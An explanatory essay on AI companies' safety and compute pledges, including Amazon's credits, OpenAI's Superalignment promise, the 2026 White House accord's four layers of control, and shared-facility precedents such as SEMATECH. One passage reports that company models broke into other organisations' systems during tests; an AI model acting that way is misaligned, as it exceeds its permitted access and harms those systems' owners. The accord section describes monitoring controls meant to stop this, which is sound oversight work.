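Amazon has pledged up to $50 million in computing credits over three years. The pledge is in dollars, not hours, so the amount of computing it buys depends on the price. At an assumed $3 an hour for one AI chip, the credits would buy about 16.7 million chip-hours, enough to run roughly 630 chips continuously for the three years. At $6 an hour, they would be enough for about 315 chips.

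For scale, NVIDIA (2025) announced two machines for Argonne, one with 10,000 chips and the other with 100,000. The smaller could supply Amazon's 16.7 million hours in about ten weeks and the larger in a week. The Argonne chips are newer than some that Amazon rents out, so this comparison may make the donation look larger than it is. But for a university group with eight chips of its own, a hundredth of the credits would be a large increase, equal to about six more chips running continuously for three years.

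The 630 chips are a maximum. *AWS раздаст $100 млн долларов облачными кредитами* (2026), which covers the February version of the programme, reports that Amazon does not guarantee to hand out the full amount or to fund every suitable applicant. If eligible projects won 60% of the credits and used 80% of what they won, the $50 million would fall to $24 million, or 8 million hours, which is about 300 chips. Amazon would still have kept its commitment, because "up to $50 million" sets no minimum.

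Under both the February and October programmes, Amazon applies the credits to existing contracts. This saves months of procurement for laboratories that are already customers, but is less useful to teams without a contract, which may need the computing most.

It is also hard to judge how much computing a donation adds. Suppose a laboratory already spends $1 million a year with Amazon and receives $300,000 in credits. If it runs the same experiments as before, the donation cuts its bill without adding any computing, and the public gains only if the laboratory spends the saving well. If it keeps spending $1 million of its own money and runs $1.3 million worth of experiments, the whole donation pays for additional computing. Amazon would report $300,000 of credits used in both cases.

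### What a credit costs the donor

Companies normally value credits at the price a customer would pay, which can be far more than the credits cost the company. Suppose running an otherwise idle chip costs Amazon 50 cents an hour in electricity and upkeep. Giving away 16.7 million idle hours would then cost Amazon about $8 million, compared with the $50 million stated in the press release.

If every chip has a paying customer waiting, Amazon loses the $3 it could have charged for each hour it gives to a researcher. It would have spent the 50 cents either way, so the donation costs the full $50 million. If half the hours come from idle chips and half from chips that Amazon could have rented out, the cost is about $29 million.

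The researchers may value the donated computing time differently again. If a team would have paid no more than $1 an hour from its own budget, the donation is worth $16.7 million to that team, although the research could be worth much more or less to everyone else. The $50 million figure is still reasonable for checking whether Amazon delivered what it offered, but it doesn't measure what the donation cost Amazon.

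The gap between a donation's stated value and its cost to the donor is wider for software and model access. An extra copy of a program costs its maker almost nothing, but the company can still value it at the full licence fee. Running a model for someone uses chips, but the price per token also has to recover the cost of training the model, which the company has already paid. A cash donation costs the donor its stated value. Anthropic pledged $150 million to the Genesis Mission and the same sum to Claude Corps, a scheme in which 1,000 paid fellows teach charities to use its models. Associated Press' *Anthropic announces ‘Claude Corps’ to teach nonprofits to use AI more effectively* (2026) reports that the scheme covers the fellows' pay and $10,000 grants to at least 400 organisations, along with free credits. Much of the Claude Corps pledge therefore has to be paid in cash. Other pledges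 combine cash and donated services without giving the proportions, such as the $200 million of grants, credits and technical support that Anthropic announced with the Gates Foundation.

This makes credits an awkward way to deal with a shortage. Researchers most need donated computing time when chips are scarce, which is also when donating it costs companies the most. *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, notes that it was unclear how companies would set capacity aside for scientists when demand and prices were so high. A donor under that pressure can give researchers low priority, offer them older chips or delay most of the credits until the final year.

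A pledge in chip-hours that specified the type of chip and the delivery dates would remove much of this freedom. It would also shift the risk of a price rise from the researchers to the donor. If the price of a chip-hour rises from $3 to $4, Amazon's $50 million buys 12.5 million hours, a quarter fewer than before. If the price falls to $2, it buys 25 million hours, so dollar credits aren't always the worse deal. However, they make it impossible to know in advance how much research a pledge will support.

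### The pilot for a national research resource

The United States had already tried pooling donated computing on a smaller scale. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation began a two-year pilot of the National AI Research Resource with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, non-profits and foundations. Researchers applied through a common process and received time on government supercomputers, cloud credits or access to models.

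Nvidia pledged $30 million in technology and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. The government announced the first 35 projects in May 2024, four months after the launch. This was quick for shared infrastructure, and it was possible because most of the machines already existed and the agencies had allocated supercomputer time to scientists for decades.

The pilot was much smaller than the plan it was meant to test, a permanent resource that a federal task force proposed in 2023 at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. The Nvidia and Microsoft pledges together come to about 2% of that. In 2025 the foundation began looking for an organisation to run a permanent operations centre, which would coordinate the resource but not supply its chips. As long as the resource depends on donors, its operators will have to keep persuading them to renew their pledges.

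On the public evidence, companies have not filled the gap, although the Genesis Mission's headline pledge of $2.4 billion is close to what the task force wanted. The task force asked for a budget that researchers in any field could draw on through one system, whereas the October pledges are eleven separate promises, some with no dates, for a programme whose priorities the government sets.

### Access and marketing

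Donated computing probably gives researchers resources they would otherwise lack. A biologist who wins an allocation can run an experiment this year without persuading a funding committee to buy hardware, and the donor may also supply engineers who know how to run the hardware. Anthropic has promised training and technical help to agencies starting their first AI projects. Federal contracts bring in less than 1% of its revenue, according to CoinGape, so the help isn't simply a discount for its main customer.

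A company with few government customers has good reason to want more. Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the consultancy Thoughtworks who approved of the arrangement, told Host that companies were contributing to the Genesis Mission at a cost and that "the revenue will flow". Anthropic and OpenAI set a precedent in August 2025, when each offered federal agencies its models for $1 for a year. Constellation Research's *Anthropic matches OpenAI $1 deal for US government* (2025) interpreted the offers as a bet on profitable contracts later.

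Amazon's other credit programmes are harder to describe as philanthropy. MeriTalk's *AWS Unveils Classified Cloud for Defense Contractors, New Funding Initiatives* reports that Amazon has offered up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030 to American intelligence agencies that move work onto its cloud, twenty times its $50 million Genesis pledge. The company also plans to invest up to $50 billion in computing infrastructure for government customers, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Launches First Enterprise Cloud Authorized for Secret/Restricted Data*. By comparison, the Genesis pledge is a small marketing expense that gets scientists used to Amazon's cloud.

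A laboratory that spends three years on one company's cloud writes software for it, moves data onto it and trains staff to use it. Suppose switching to a rival would then cost $400,000. When the credits run out, the company can charge up to $400,000 more than its rival before the laboratory would save money by leaving. Lilly similarly argues that Nvidia's donations will lead young scientists to build on its chips and software.

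Federal rules gave companies another reason to join. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* reports that large teams bidding for money from a $293 million Genesis fund had to include a private-sector partner. More companies than universities or laboratories took part in the resulting 278 projects, although universities lead 168 of them. A company that laboratories know as a generous supplier is well placed to be asked to join a team.

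I don't think these two readings conflict: a researcher can do excellent work on computing that a company donated to win business.

 

The risk of dependence is smaller where the laboratories can change suppliers. In an Nvidia blog post that EconoTimes summarised, Gil estimated that keeping costs down would require about 75% of the tokens used by the national laboratories to come from open models, which anyone can run and adapt. A laboratory can move an open model from one cloud to another, though the model will probably still run on Nvidia's chips.

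### Computing for safety research

Very little of the Genesis computing is meant for AI safety. The White House announced 18 scientific challenges for the programme in July, on subjects such as childhood cancer, the electricity grid and the design of weapons components. None is about testing AI models or making them safer. The closest is probably a project that uses AI to detect biological threats.

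Companies have made separate and mostly smaller pledges for safety. Nvidia's pledge to UK safety researchers is unusually large, worth a quarter as much as its pledge to American science over the same number of years. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which began in July 2025, funds outside research on making AI systems behave as people intend. It offered grants of up to £1 million per project, and Amazon added up to £5 million in cloud credits. OpenAI later contributed a $7.5 million grant. Researchers can use the grants to pay for staff and the credits to run experiments.

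Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, lets selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to fix security flaws in their own software. Anthropic had held the model back from general release because of its ability to find such flaws. The company pledged up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

The participants include Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, which could easily have paid for their own use. But no one else could sell them permission to use the model, so the dollar value of the credits is a poor measure of what they gained. Both the permission and the credits matter to volunteers who maintain free software. The work protects the public from attacks that AI makes easier, but it doesn't test whether the model itself is safe.

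Safety researchers often need to examine a model's weights or retrain it freely to see how its behaviour changes. They can't do this with credits for the developer's website or programming interface, which let them send the model questions and study its answers. They need their own copy of the model and enough chips to run it, so general cloud credits and an open model can be more useful than a larger allowance for a closed one.

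Safety researchers also need to be able to publish findings that embarrass the donor. A materials scientist's results are unlikely to embarrass Anthropic or OpenAI, but a safety researcher may be looking for failures that would. If the company decides each year who gets credits, a researcher has a reason to soften criticism of it. Letting a public body choose the projects, as the Alignment Project does, reduces that pressure. This works better for cloud computing than for access to a closed model, which the developer can still withdraw. Pooled cash, such as the industry's AI Safety Fund, leaves researchers free to choose a supplier. Computing that a developer reserves for its own safety staff, as OpenAI promised to do in 2023 with 20% of its supply, gives outsiders no access.

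## Promises about a firm's own computing power, staff and controls

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", but disbanded it ten months later.

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that the OpenAI team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever never received anything close to 20%, according to about six people who knew its work. The team drew on OpenAI's ordinary computing budget. Managers reassessed that budget every quarter and routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. After resigning, Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then on OpenAI's board,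 voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike in public. They thanked him, wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model, and put more weight on testing models in development than on theoretical work about future ones. In the parts Kahn quotes, they neither confirm nor deny a shortfall. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike complained under his own name, and his account agrees with theirs on the main point.

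It's less clear that OpenAI had broken its promise by then. One source told Kahn that the company never explained how it would calculate the 20%. Suppose it had the use of 50,000 chips in July 2023, so that 20% was 10,000 chips. The wording allows very different schedules (a chip-year is one chip running for a year):

| Schedule | Due after ten months | Due over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 8,333 chip-years | 40,000 chip-years |
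| 5% in every year | 2,083 chip-years | 10,000 chip-years |
| 1% a year for three years, then 17% | 417 chip-years | 10,000 chip-years |

If the team had received 400 chip-years by May 2024, the delivery rate would be 5% under the most generous schedule and 96% under the one that leaves most of the computing to the final year.

### Four tests of a pledge

Outsiders can check a pledge like OpenAI's only if it states what total the percentage is taken from, what period it covers, who the recipient is and who verifies delivery.

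OpenAI was fairly exact about the base for its percentage. "Secured to date" meant its supply in July 2023, although "secured" might include chips it had ordered and not yet received. With a fixed base, the recipient's share of the company's computing power shrinks as the company grows. If OpenAI's supply rose from 50,000 chips to 500,000, the 10,000 promised chips would fall from 20% of it to 2%. Promising a percentage of current supply avoids this, but outsiders would need to know that supply to check the promise, and a developer may not want its rivals to learn it.

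The commitment needs delivery dates within the four-year period, as the table shows. That is a long time in AI, and a company that leaves most of its contribution until the end can reorganise, change its mind or lose its chief scientist before delivering it.

While the team existed, it seemed clear who would receive the computing power OpenAI had pledged. When the company closed the team and moved about 25 people to other jobs, the pledge didn't specify who should get the remainder. OpenAI could have counted any safety work elsewhere in the company, and safety work can be defined broadly. For example, training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it safer but also makes it a better product, and developers would do much of this work without a pledge. If all of it counts, a company might reach 20% by relabelling existing work, without devoting any more computing power to safety.

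Verification would have been technically easy because large computing clusters keep records of which team ran which job on how many chips. An auditor could have added up the team's usage without reading its research, but OpenAI had not asked anyone outside the company to do this. The public learned of the shortfall from employees, who had strong reasons to keep quiet. Kahn reports that OpenAI required departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their equity for criticising the company. Altman said the company had never enforced the clause and was changing it.

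A pledge could pass all four tests in a few lines. OpenAI could have promised the team 10,000 chips in every quarter from October 2023 to September 2027, named a successor in case the team closed, and let an outside auditor publish the quarterly total. There are good reasons not to promise this. With 25 people, the team would have had 400 chips per person, perhaps more than it could use well, and unused chips would have sat idle while other researchers waited. OpenAI could have addressed this by counting the hours it offered rather than the hours the team used. The harder problem for a company is that a precise pledge stops managers from taking the chips back when a product needs them, although the pledge is valuable to the team for that reason.

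### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

In the same month as OpenAI's announcement, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made broader promises at the White House. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* notes that the commitments were non-binding and covered only future models more capable than those then available. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second group that September and presented the promises as something companies could do while the administration worked on regulation. Apple joined in 2024, bringing the total to 16.

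The eight commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft, reporting what models can and can't do, and researching the risks to society. Several set no threshold. For example, the companies promised to invest in the security of their weights, but they didn't say how much they would spend or how hard the weights should be to steal.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their behaviour. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for securing model weights was only 17%, mostly because 11 companies had disclosed nothing the rubric could credit and so scored zero. The other five must have averaged about 54%.

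The scores measure disclosure, and a company's conduct can be better or worse than what it publishes. A company that protects its weights with excellent physical and digital security but never describes those measures would score lower than one that publishes an impressive policy its engineers ignore. OpenAI's 83% also does not cover the Superalignment promise, which was not among the eight commitments.

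This limit matters most for security, because a company that discloses how it protects its models could help thieves. Some of those eleven zeros may belong to companies with competent security teams, but neither the public nor other companies can tell which ones. Companies need to know how careful their rivals are before they spend more on security themselves. An outside examiner could inspect each company's security privately and publish only whether it met a stated standard.

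Wang and colleagues want companies to disclose how they meet their commitments without being asked, and in a form that others can verify. They also recommend clearer commitments and more attention to the supply chains behind AI products, since one company often builds on another's model. Judging by the 2023 promises, signing a commitment is much quicker than agreeing on what it requires. Independent researchers carried out this assessment on their own initiative, and the published version appeared more than two years after the first signatures.

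### When rivals don't stop

A vague promise lets a firm do less than people expected, but a firm can also rewrite a clear one. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for matching safeguards to its models' abilities, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It replaced the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

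The change makes sense for a firm in a race. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival can pause for three months and still lead by three. A company only one month ahead would fall two months behind if it paused that long, and someone else may still build the dangerous models it was worried about. Under the revised pledge, only the company with the six-month lead would pause.

However, companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the pledge now lapses when the public would most want it to hold. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is "significant". In the revision's favour, a promise that a firm would abandon under pressure has little value, and a weaker promise that it means to keep may be more useful to people planning around it.

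Anthropic has also tried conditional promises. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic describes a June 2026 pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same. He dismisses it as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse. It resembled an assurance contract that takes effect only if everyone signs, but nobody was collecting signatures, and any developer anywhere could block it by not joining.

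Competition can also push in the other direction, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

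He is not a neutral witness, but recent events partly fit his account. In September 2026 Anthropic committed, without waiting for anyone else, to bring in independent evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. OpenAI has since arranged for four evaluators to work inside its laboratories. It may have been copying Anthropic, but both companies were also under pressure that summer after their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and that pressure might have led OpenAI to do the same anyway.

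Outside evaluators cost a developer some money and cause it some embarrassment, but they don't stop it from training its next model. Rivals will therefore probably match each other's promises to use evaluators long before they match promises to pause.

### Four layers and two deadlines

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It fills one page, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Amazon's founder and the leaders of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

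The companies agreed to put four layers of control around their models:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to stop it from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
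- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and oversees the repairs.

This is close to how large companies already manage financial reporting. Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, but they follow common accounting rules and can face legal penalties for bad work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the AI accord has no common auditor and no single testing method. A company that finds one evaluator too strict could hire a more lenient one the next year. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the planned standards authority might eventually give auditors common tests.

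At first the accord had no dates. On 3 December, after 65 days, the administration's AI task force and the companies set some. Reuters gives the schedule:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | have minimum internal standards in place, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

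These deadlines make the accord easier to check, because it will be clear by New Year's Day whether each company has hired an auditor. But the auditor doesn't need to have examined anything by then. A company that signs a contract on 31 December meets the deadline, and its auditor then has a month before the board committee is due to meet. The minimum standards are due on the same day as the committee's review, so some committees may review controls that are only a few days old.

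Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company will face no penalty for missing a date. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". A late company would have to explain itself to the task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and probably to reporters. That gives the firms some reason to be on time, especially since hiring an auditor is cheap for them.

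The accord is more specific than OpenAI's 2023 promise about the period and the recipient, since it now has dates and assigns the work to a particular team and committee. It is vaguer about quantity, because the signatories promised "robust" controls, a term that could reasonably describe almost any serious effort. Each company chooses its own verifier, which reports to that company's board. Unless the companies publish those reports, outsiders will learn only that an audit took place.

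The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces a post in which Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. Its supporters have a fair case, because boards and employees can now cite a public text when a manager wants to skip a check, and the signatories include fierce competitors who might never have agreed to anything longer. The signatories also accepted that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law.

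Others thought the accord was too lenient on the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, raised the question of enforcement on the day of the signing. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the accord to mean that the United States would continue to rely on self-regulation. If companies agree, they have less reason to fear consequences for doing the minimum.

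Amodei, one of the signatories, shares some of these doubts. He has welcomed the accord for encouraging steps like his own across the industry, but he also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" and has asked for binding law. The Paris call of November 2026 is just as unclear about enforcement.

### Moving chips, people and dates

In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond controls and announced that they were moving resources from other work to safety.

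OpenAI's shift was 5 to 10% of its compute, a smaller share than the 20% it promised in 2023, but the two percentages may apply to very different totals. If OpenAI's supply had grown tenfold since July 2023, 5% of the new supply would be two and a half times as much computing as 20% of the old one. The 5 to 10% range also leaves the amount uncertain by a factor of two. An outsider would need to know OpenAI's total supply to convert the percentages into chip-hours, and how much computing safety teams had before to judge how much was new.

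On 30 November OpenAI also published a statement by Altman and Brockman that the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other frontier developers to make the same commitment. The Tech Trenches critic observes that the statement has no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body, so it would fail all four tests.

Anthropic's measures, which Amodei announced in an essay the same day, were more specific. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic wanted the extra time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.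 Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision.

Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), smaller research projects continued, and the company will postpone pre-training again if its safeguards are still not good enough in January.

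Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, so its researchers have time to study it first. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

By the four tests, the staff transfer has a clear amount and a fairly clear destination, but no period. Anthropic could keep the engineers on security for three years or return them to model training in March, and either way it would have done what it announced. The 14-day wait has an exact length, but it doesn't clearly separate capability research, which must wait, from safety research, which may start at once. An engineer who uses the new model to find errors in training data could plausibly be doing either.

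Verification is the most disputed part. The Tech Trenches critic argues that Anthropic is the only source for both ends of the delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pre-training start. He adds that Amodei's essay provides for evaluators who could judge what counts as safety research, but doesn't commit anyone to checking the 14 days or publishing a log. An embedded evaluator with access like an employee's could probably do both quite easily if Anthropic asked.

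One outside check on the delay comes from securities law. According to the same critic, the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, already disclosed that it had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new model "for more than a month". A company can face legal consequences for a false statement in a prospectus, so he accepts that the delay was real. The prospectus is better evidence than the essay alone, but it doesn't show that the delay was entirely for safety, and it gives investors no right to insist on future delays.

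Additionality is hard to judge for the same reason. If the chips or the data would not have been ready until January anyway, Anthropic lost nothing by postponing. If everything was ready in November, it may have lost a good deal. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. A developer with a three-month lead would lose half of it by waiting that long. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he referred to "costly delays" in launching models, and that the company had kept releasing new versions in recent months. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news, but an index provider was adding the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought the delay would cost.

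Anthropic's measures might not be cautious enough even if the company carried out every step as described. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction. But he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He wants developers to slow down enough to build AI safely, but he describes Anthropic's own measures only as first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time".

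## Facilities and funds that competitors pay for jointly

The main advantage of a joint facility or fund is that companies can't easily take back what they contribute. A company can reclaim chips from its own safety team whenever a product needs them, but $30 million paid into a joint testing centre is harder to recover because the centre has its own bank account, its own staff and a board that includes rivals. The drawback is that the founders have to agree on a number of terms before building starts.

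### The terms

The founding firms write the rules, usually starting with how to divide the cost. Payment in proportion to sales is easier on small firms than equal shares, but the largest firm may then ask for more votes. If it pays 60% of the budget and has one vote in six, the others can spend its money on things it doesn't want. If votes are proportional to payments, it controls the facility or fund, and the others have less reason to join.

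The founders also decide whether to reserve the facility for members or sell access to outsiders. If a share in the testing centre costs $30 million and an outsider can buy a test for $1 million, a developer that expects to need fewer than 30 tests will spend less by buying them individually. A low price for outsiders therefore discourages membership, while a high price shuts out small developers.

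Latecomers can wait to see whether the project works. Suppose four founders pay $45 million each for a $180 million centre that has a one-in-five chance of failing. If a fifth firm can join the working centre for an equal share of the cost, $36 million, its expected payment is only $28.8 million, because it pays nothing if the centre fails. The founders can remove this advantage by charging the fifth firm $45 million and dividing the money equally among themselves. Each founder then pays a net $33.75 million if the centre works and $45 million if it fails, so all five firms have an expected cost of $36 million.

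Exit terms matter most for running costs. If six members split a $30 million annual bill equally, each pays $5 million. If two leave, the other four pay $7.5 million each, and the increase may lead a third to leave. A long notice period gives the remaining members time to find a replacement or cut the budget.

### The Marine Well Containment Company

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. GAO's *Interior Has Strengthened Its Oversight of Subsea Well Containment* (2012), a report by the US Congress's auditors, puts the resulting spill at more than 4.9 million barrels of oil over 87 days. BP, which operated the well, tried several other methods before stopping the flow with a capping stack, a heavy set of valves that fits on top of a damaged well.

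Six days after BP capped its blown-out well, four of its competitors agreed to build a shared system for containing future blowouts. ConocoPhillips' *New Oil Spill Containment System to Protect Gulf of Mexico* (2010) announced that ConocoPhillips, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell had committed $1 billion to the initial costs. The system was to begin mobilising within 24 hours, work in 10,000 feet of water and contain 100,000 barrels a day. Oil companies had earlier founded the Marine Spill Response Corporation, soon after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989 (Claims Journal, 2010).

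The four founders started work on the system before they created the Marine Well Containment Company, on 10 December 2010, to own it. An interim system was ready on 17 February 2011, 211 days, or nearly seven months, after the public announcement. The company's chief executive, quoted in Offshore Energy's *Marine Well Containment Company Announces Completion and Availability of Interim Containment System*, described this as keeping a promise to deliver within six months of launching the project.

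The interim system was smaller than the one in the announcement. It could handle 60,000 barrels a day in 8,000 feet of water, just enough for the BP spill, which had averaged about 56,000 barrels a day. Industry representatives told GAO that the new equipment was mostly existing technology that engineers had modified. OE Digital's *Containment system soon in operation* adds that the company relied partly on vessels and equipment that others would lend in an emergency. These shortcuts help explain why the interim system was ready so quickly. The founders had promised the full system for 2012, but it was still being built and tested after that year ended.

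Massey (2011), chief executive of the Marine Well Containment Company, told a government advisory committee that the company's ten members had equal shares and votes. BP, Apache, Anadarko, BHP Billiton, Statoil and Hess had joined the four founders by the end of March 2011. The Maritime Executive's *Marine Well Containment Company Establishes Membership* (2011) reports that the ten had operated about 70% of the deepwater wells drilled in the US part of the Gulf from 2007 to 2009. If the members divided $1 billion equally, the six newcomers cut each founder's cost from $250 million to $100 million. A company that drilled only occasionally could buy access for one well at a time.

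### How much the oil companies volunteered

The government had suspended some offshore drilling after the explosion and was rewriting its guidance while the companies built their system.

| Date | Companies | Government |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2010 | four founders commit $1 billion | drilling suspension in force |
| 12 October 2010 | | lifts the suspension |
| 8 November 2010 | | notice on containment equipment takes effect |
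| 10 December 2010 | create the joint company | |
| 17 February 2011 | interim system ready | |
| 28 February 2011 | | issues first permit under the new guidance |

The founders made their promise 110 days before the November notice, so the notice can't have prompted it. But they had good reason to expect something like it, and they were losing money while they waited. If each idle rig cost $500,000 a day, a founder with five would lose $250 million in 100 days, a quarter of the $1 billion. ExxonMobil acknowledges in *The energy industry’s joint safety venture, Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC)* that one aim was to allow new permits.

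By the time the interim system was ready, the regulator was openly pressing companies on containment. Its director, Michael Bromwich, called containment "the principal issue that has delayed our ability to issue deep water permits" in a speech that the oil industry's trade association, API, quoted with approval. *Testimony on “Gulf of Mexico”* (Massey, 2011) says all six later members joined in 2011, so they knew about the notice when they paid.

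Under the mildly worded notice, BOEMRE, the regulator, would evaluate whether companies had shown that they could get and use adequate containment equipment. BOEMRE's guide *Approval Requirements for Activities That Involve the Use of a Subsea Blowout* presents the notice as an application of existing regulations. But officials told GAO that every permit application approved under the notice had included a containment plan, so in practice a company without access to the equipment could expect not to get a permit.

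The regulator asked only that operators have access to containment equipment, so they didn't have to join any particular containment company. This left room for a second group, the Helix Well Containment Group. JPT's *Cooperative Containment Groups* lists 13 mostly smaller operators as members. *Gulf Rig Permits Pick-Up* (Buchanan, 2011) reports that four deepwater permits between late February and March 2011 relied on Helix equipment. Chevron received a permit in late March using the larger containment company's capping stack. The big companies therefore couldn't use their system to keep smaller rivals out of the Gulf.

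The founders' promise was voluntary in that no law required it, but it is weak evidence that competitors will spend $1 billion on safety when their business can continue without it. It more strongly suggests that four large companies can agree on terms and produce a basic version of a facility within a year once they want one. It is less certain how well that version would have worked in a real blowout. The regulator watched a test in February 2011, but GAO found a year later that officials had included containment in only two unannounced spill drills and had set no timetable for more.

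### SEMATECH

SEMATECH, the American chip industry's joint research centre, had more founders and much more public money. Japanese chip makers overtook their American competitors in world sales in the mid-1980s, and in 1987, 14 American companies, including IBM, Intel and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH in response. A 1984 law on joint research gave them some legal protection. The members together contributed about $100 million a year, and the Defense Department contributed about the same amount.

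Members paid 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $50 million therefore paid 2% of its sales, while one with sales of $5 billion paid 0.3%. The maximum kept the largest firms from paying for almost everything, but the minimum gave small firms a reason to stay out.

SEMATECH's founders first considered making chips together, but that would have required them to share their production methods, which were a large part of what they competed on. The consortium soon turned to developing manufacturing processes, and then mainly to working with the American suppliers of its members' machines. Every member wanted better machines, and none had to reveal much about its own factories to get them. SEMATECH paid suppliers to improve their tools, tested the tools and helped the industry agree on what it would need next.

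LSI Logic, Micron and Harris left in the early 1990s after the change of aim, partly because they had joined for research on production processes and saw less use in helping suppliers. The narrower task had made cooperation possible for the other 11 members, which stayed.

*High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) compared the research spending of SEMATECH's members with that of other American chip companies before and after 1987. It estimated that SEMATECH led its members to cut their total research spending by about 9%, or roughly $300 million a year.

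The fall in research spending may not mean that the consortium failed. If 14 companies each spend $5 million testing the same machine, they spend $70 million in total. If they test it once, together and more thoroughly, for $15 million, they spend $55 million less and may know more than before. Irwin and Klenow had set out to determine whether the consortium helped companies share research in this way or committed them to research they would otherwise neglect. Committing them to neglected research should raise spending, so the fall pointed to sharing.

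It also weakened the argument for the public half of the budget. Companies that save money by cooperating have a reason to fund the cooperation themselves, and SEMATECH's members later proposed doing so. The consortium continued after federal funding ended in 1996. That doesn't prove the companies would have started it without the government's $100 million a year, since nobody knew in the early years whether it would work.

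A joint AI testing centre could have the same effect on its members' own testing budgets. This would be less clearly harmless than with chip-making tools. Some duplicate testing is useful because two teams that test a model separately may find different failures.

American companies regained the lead in world chip sales in the early 1990s, and SEMATECH's supporters gave it some of the credit. They noted that American toolmakers had also recovered and that SEMATECH's members found their suppliers' machines more reliable. Sceptics pointed instead to Intel's growth, which came largely from its microprocessor designs, to South Korean companies taking the memory-chip market from Japan, to Japan's economic slump, and to a 1986 trade agreement that had set minimum prices for some chips. SEMATECH probably helped the toolmakers, but the timing of the wider recovery is weak evidence that the consortium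 caused it.

### Paying for software that everyone uses

In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from the memory of web servers. OpenSSL is free software that encrypted a large part of the world's web traffic at the time. Very profitable companies depended on it, but the project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations.

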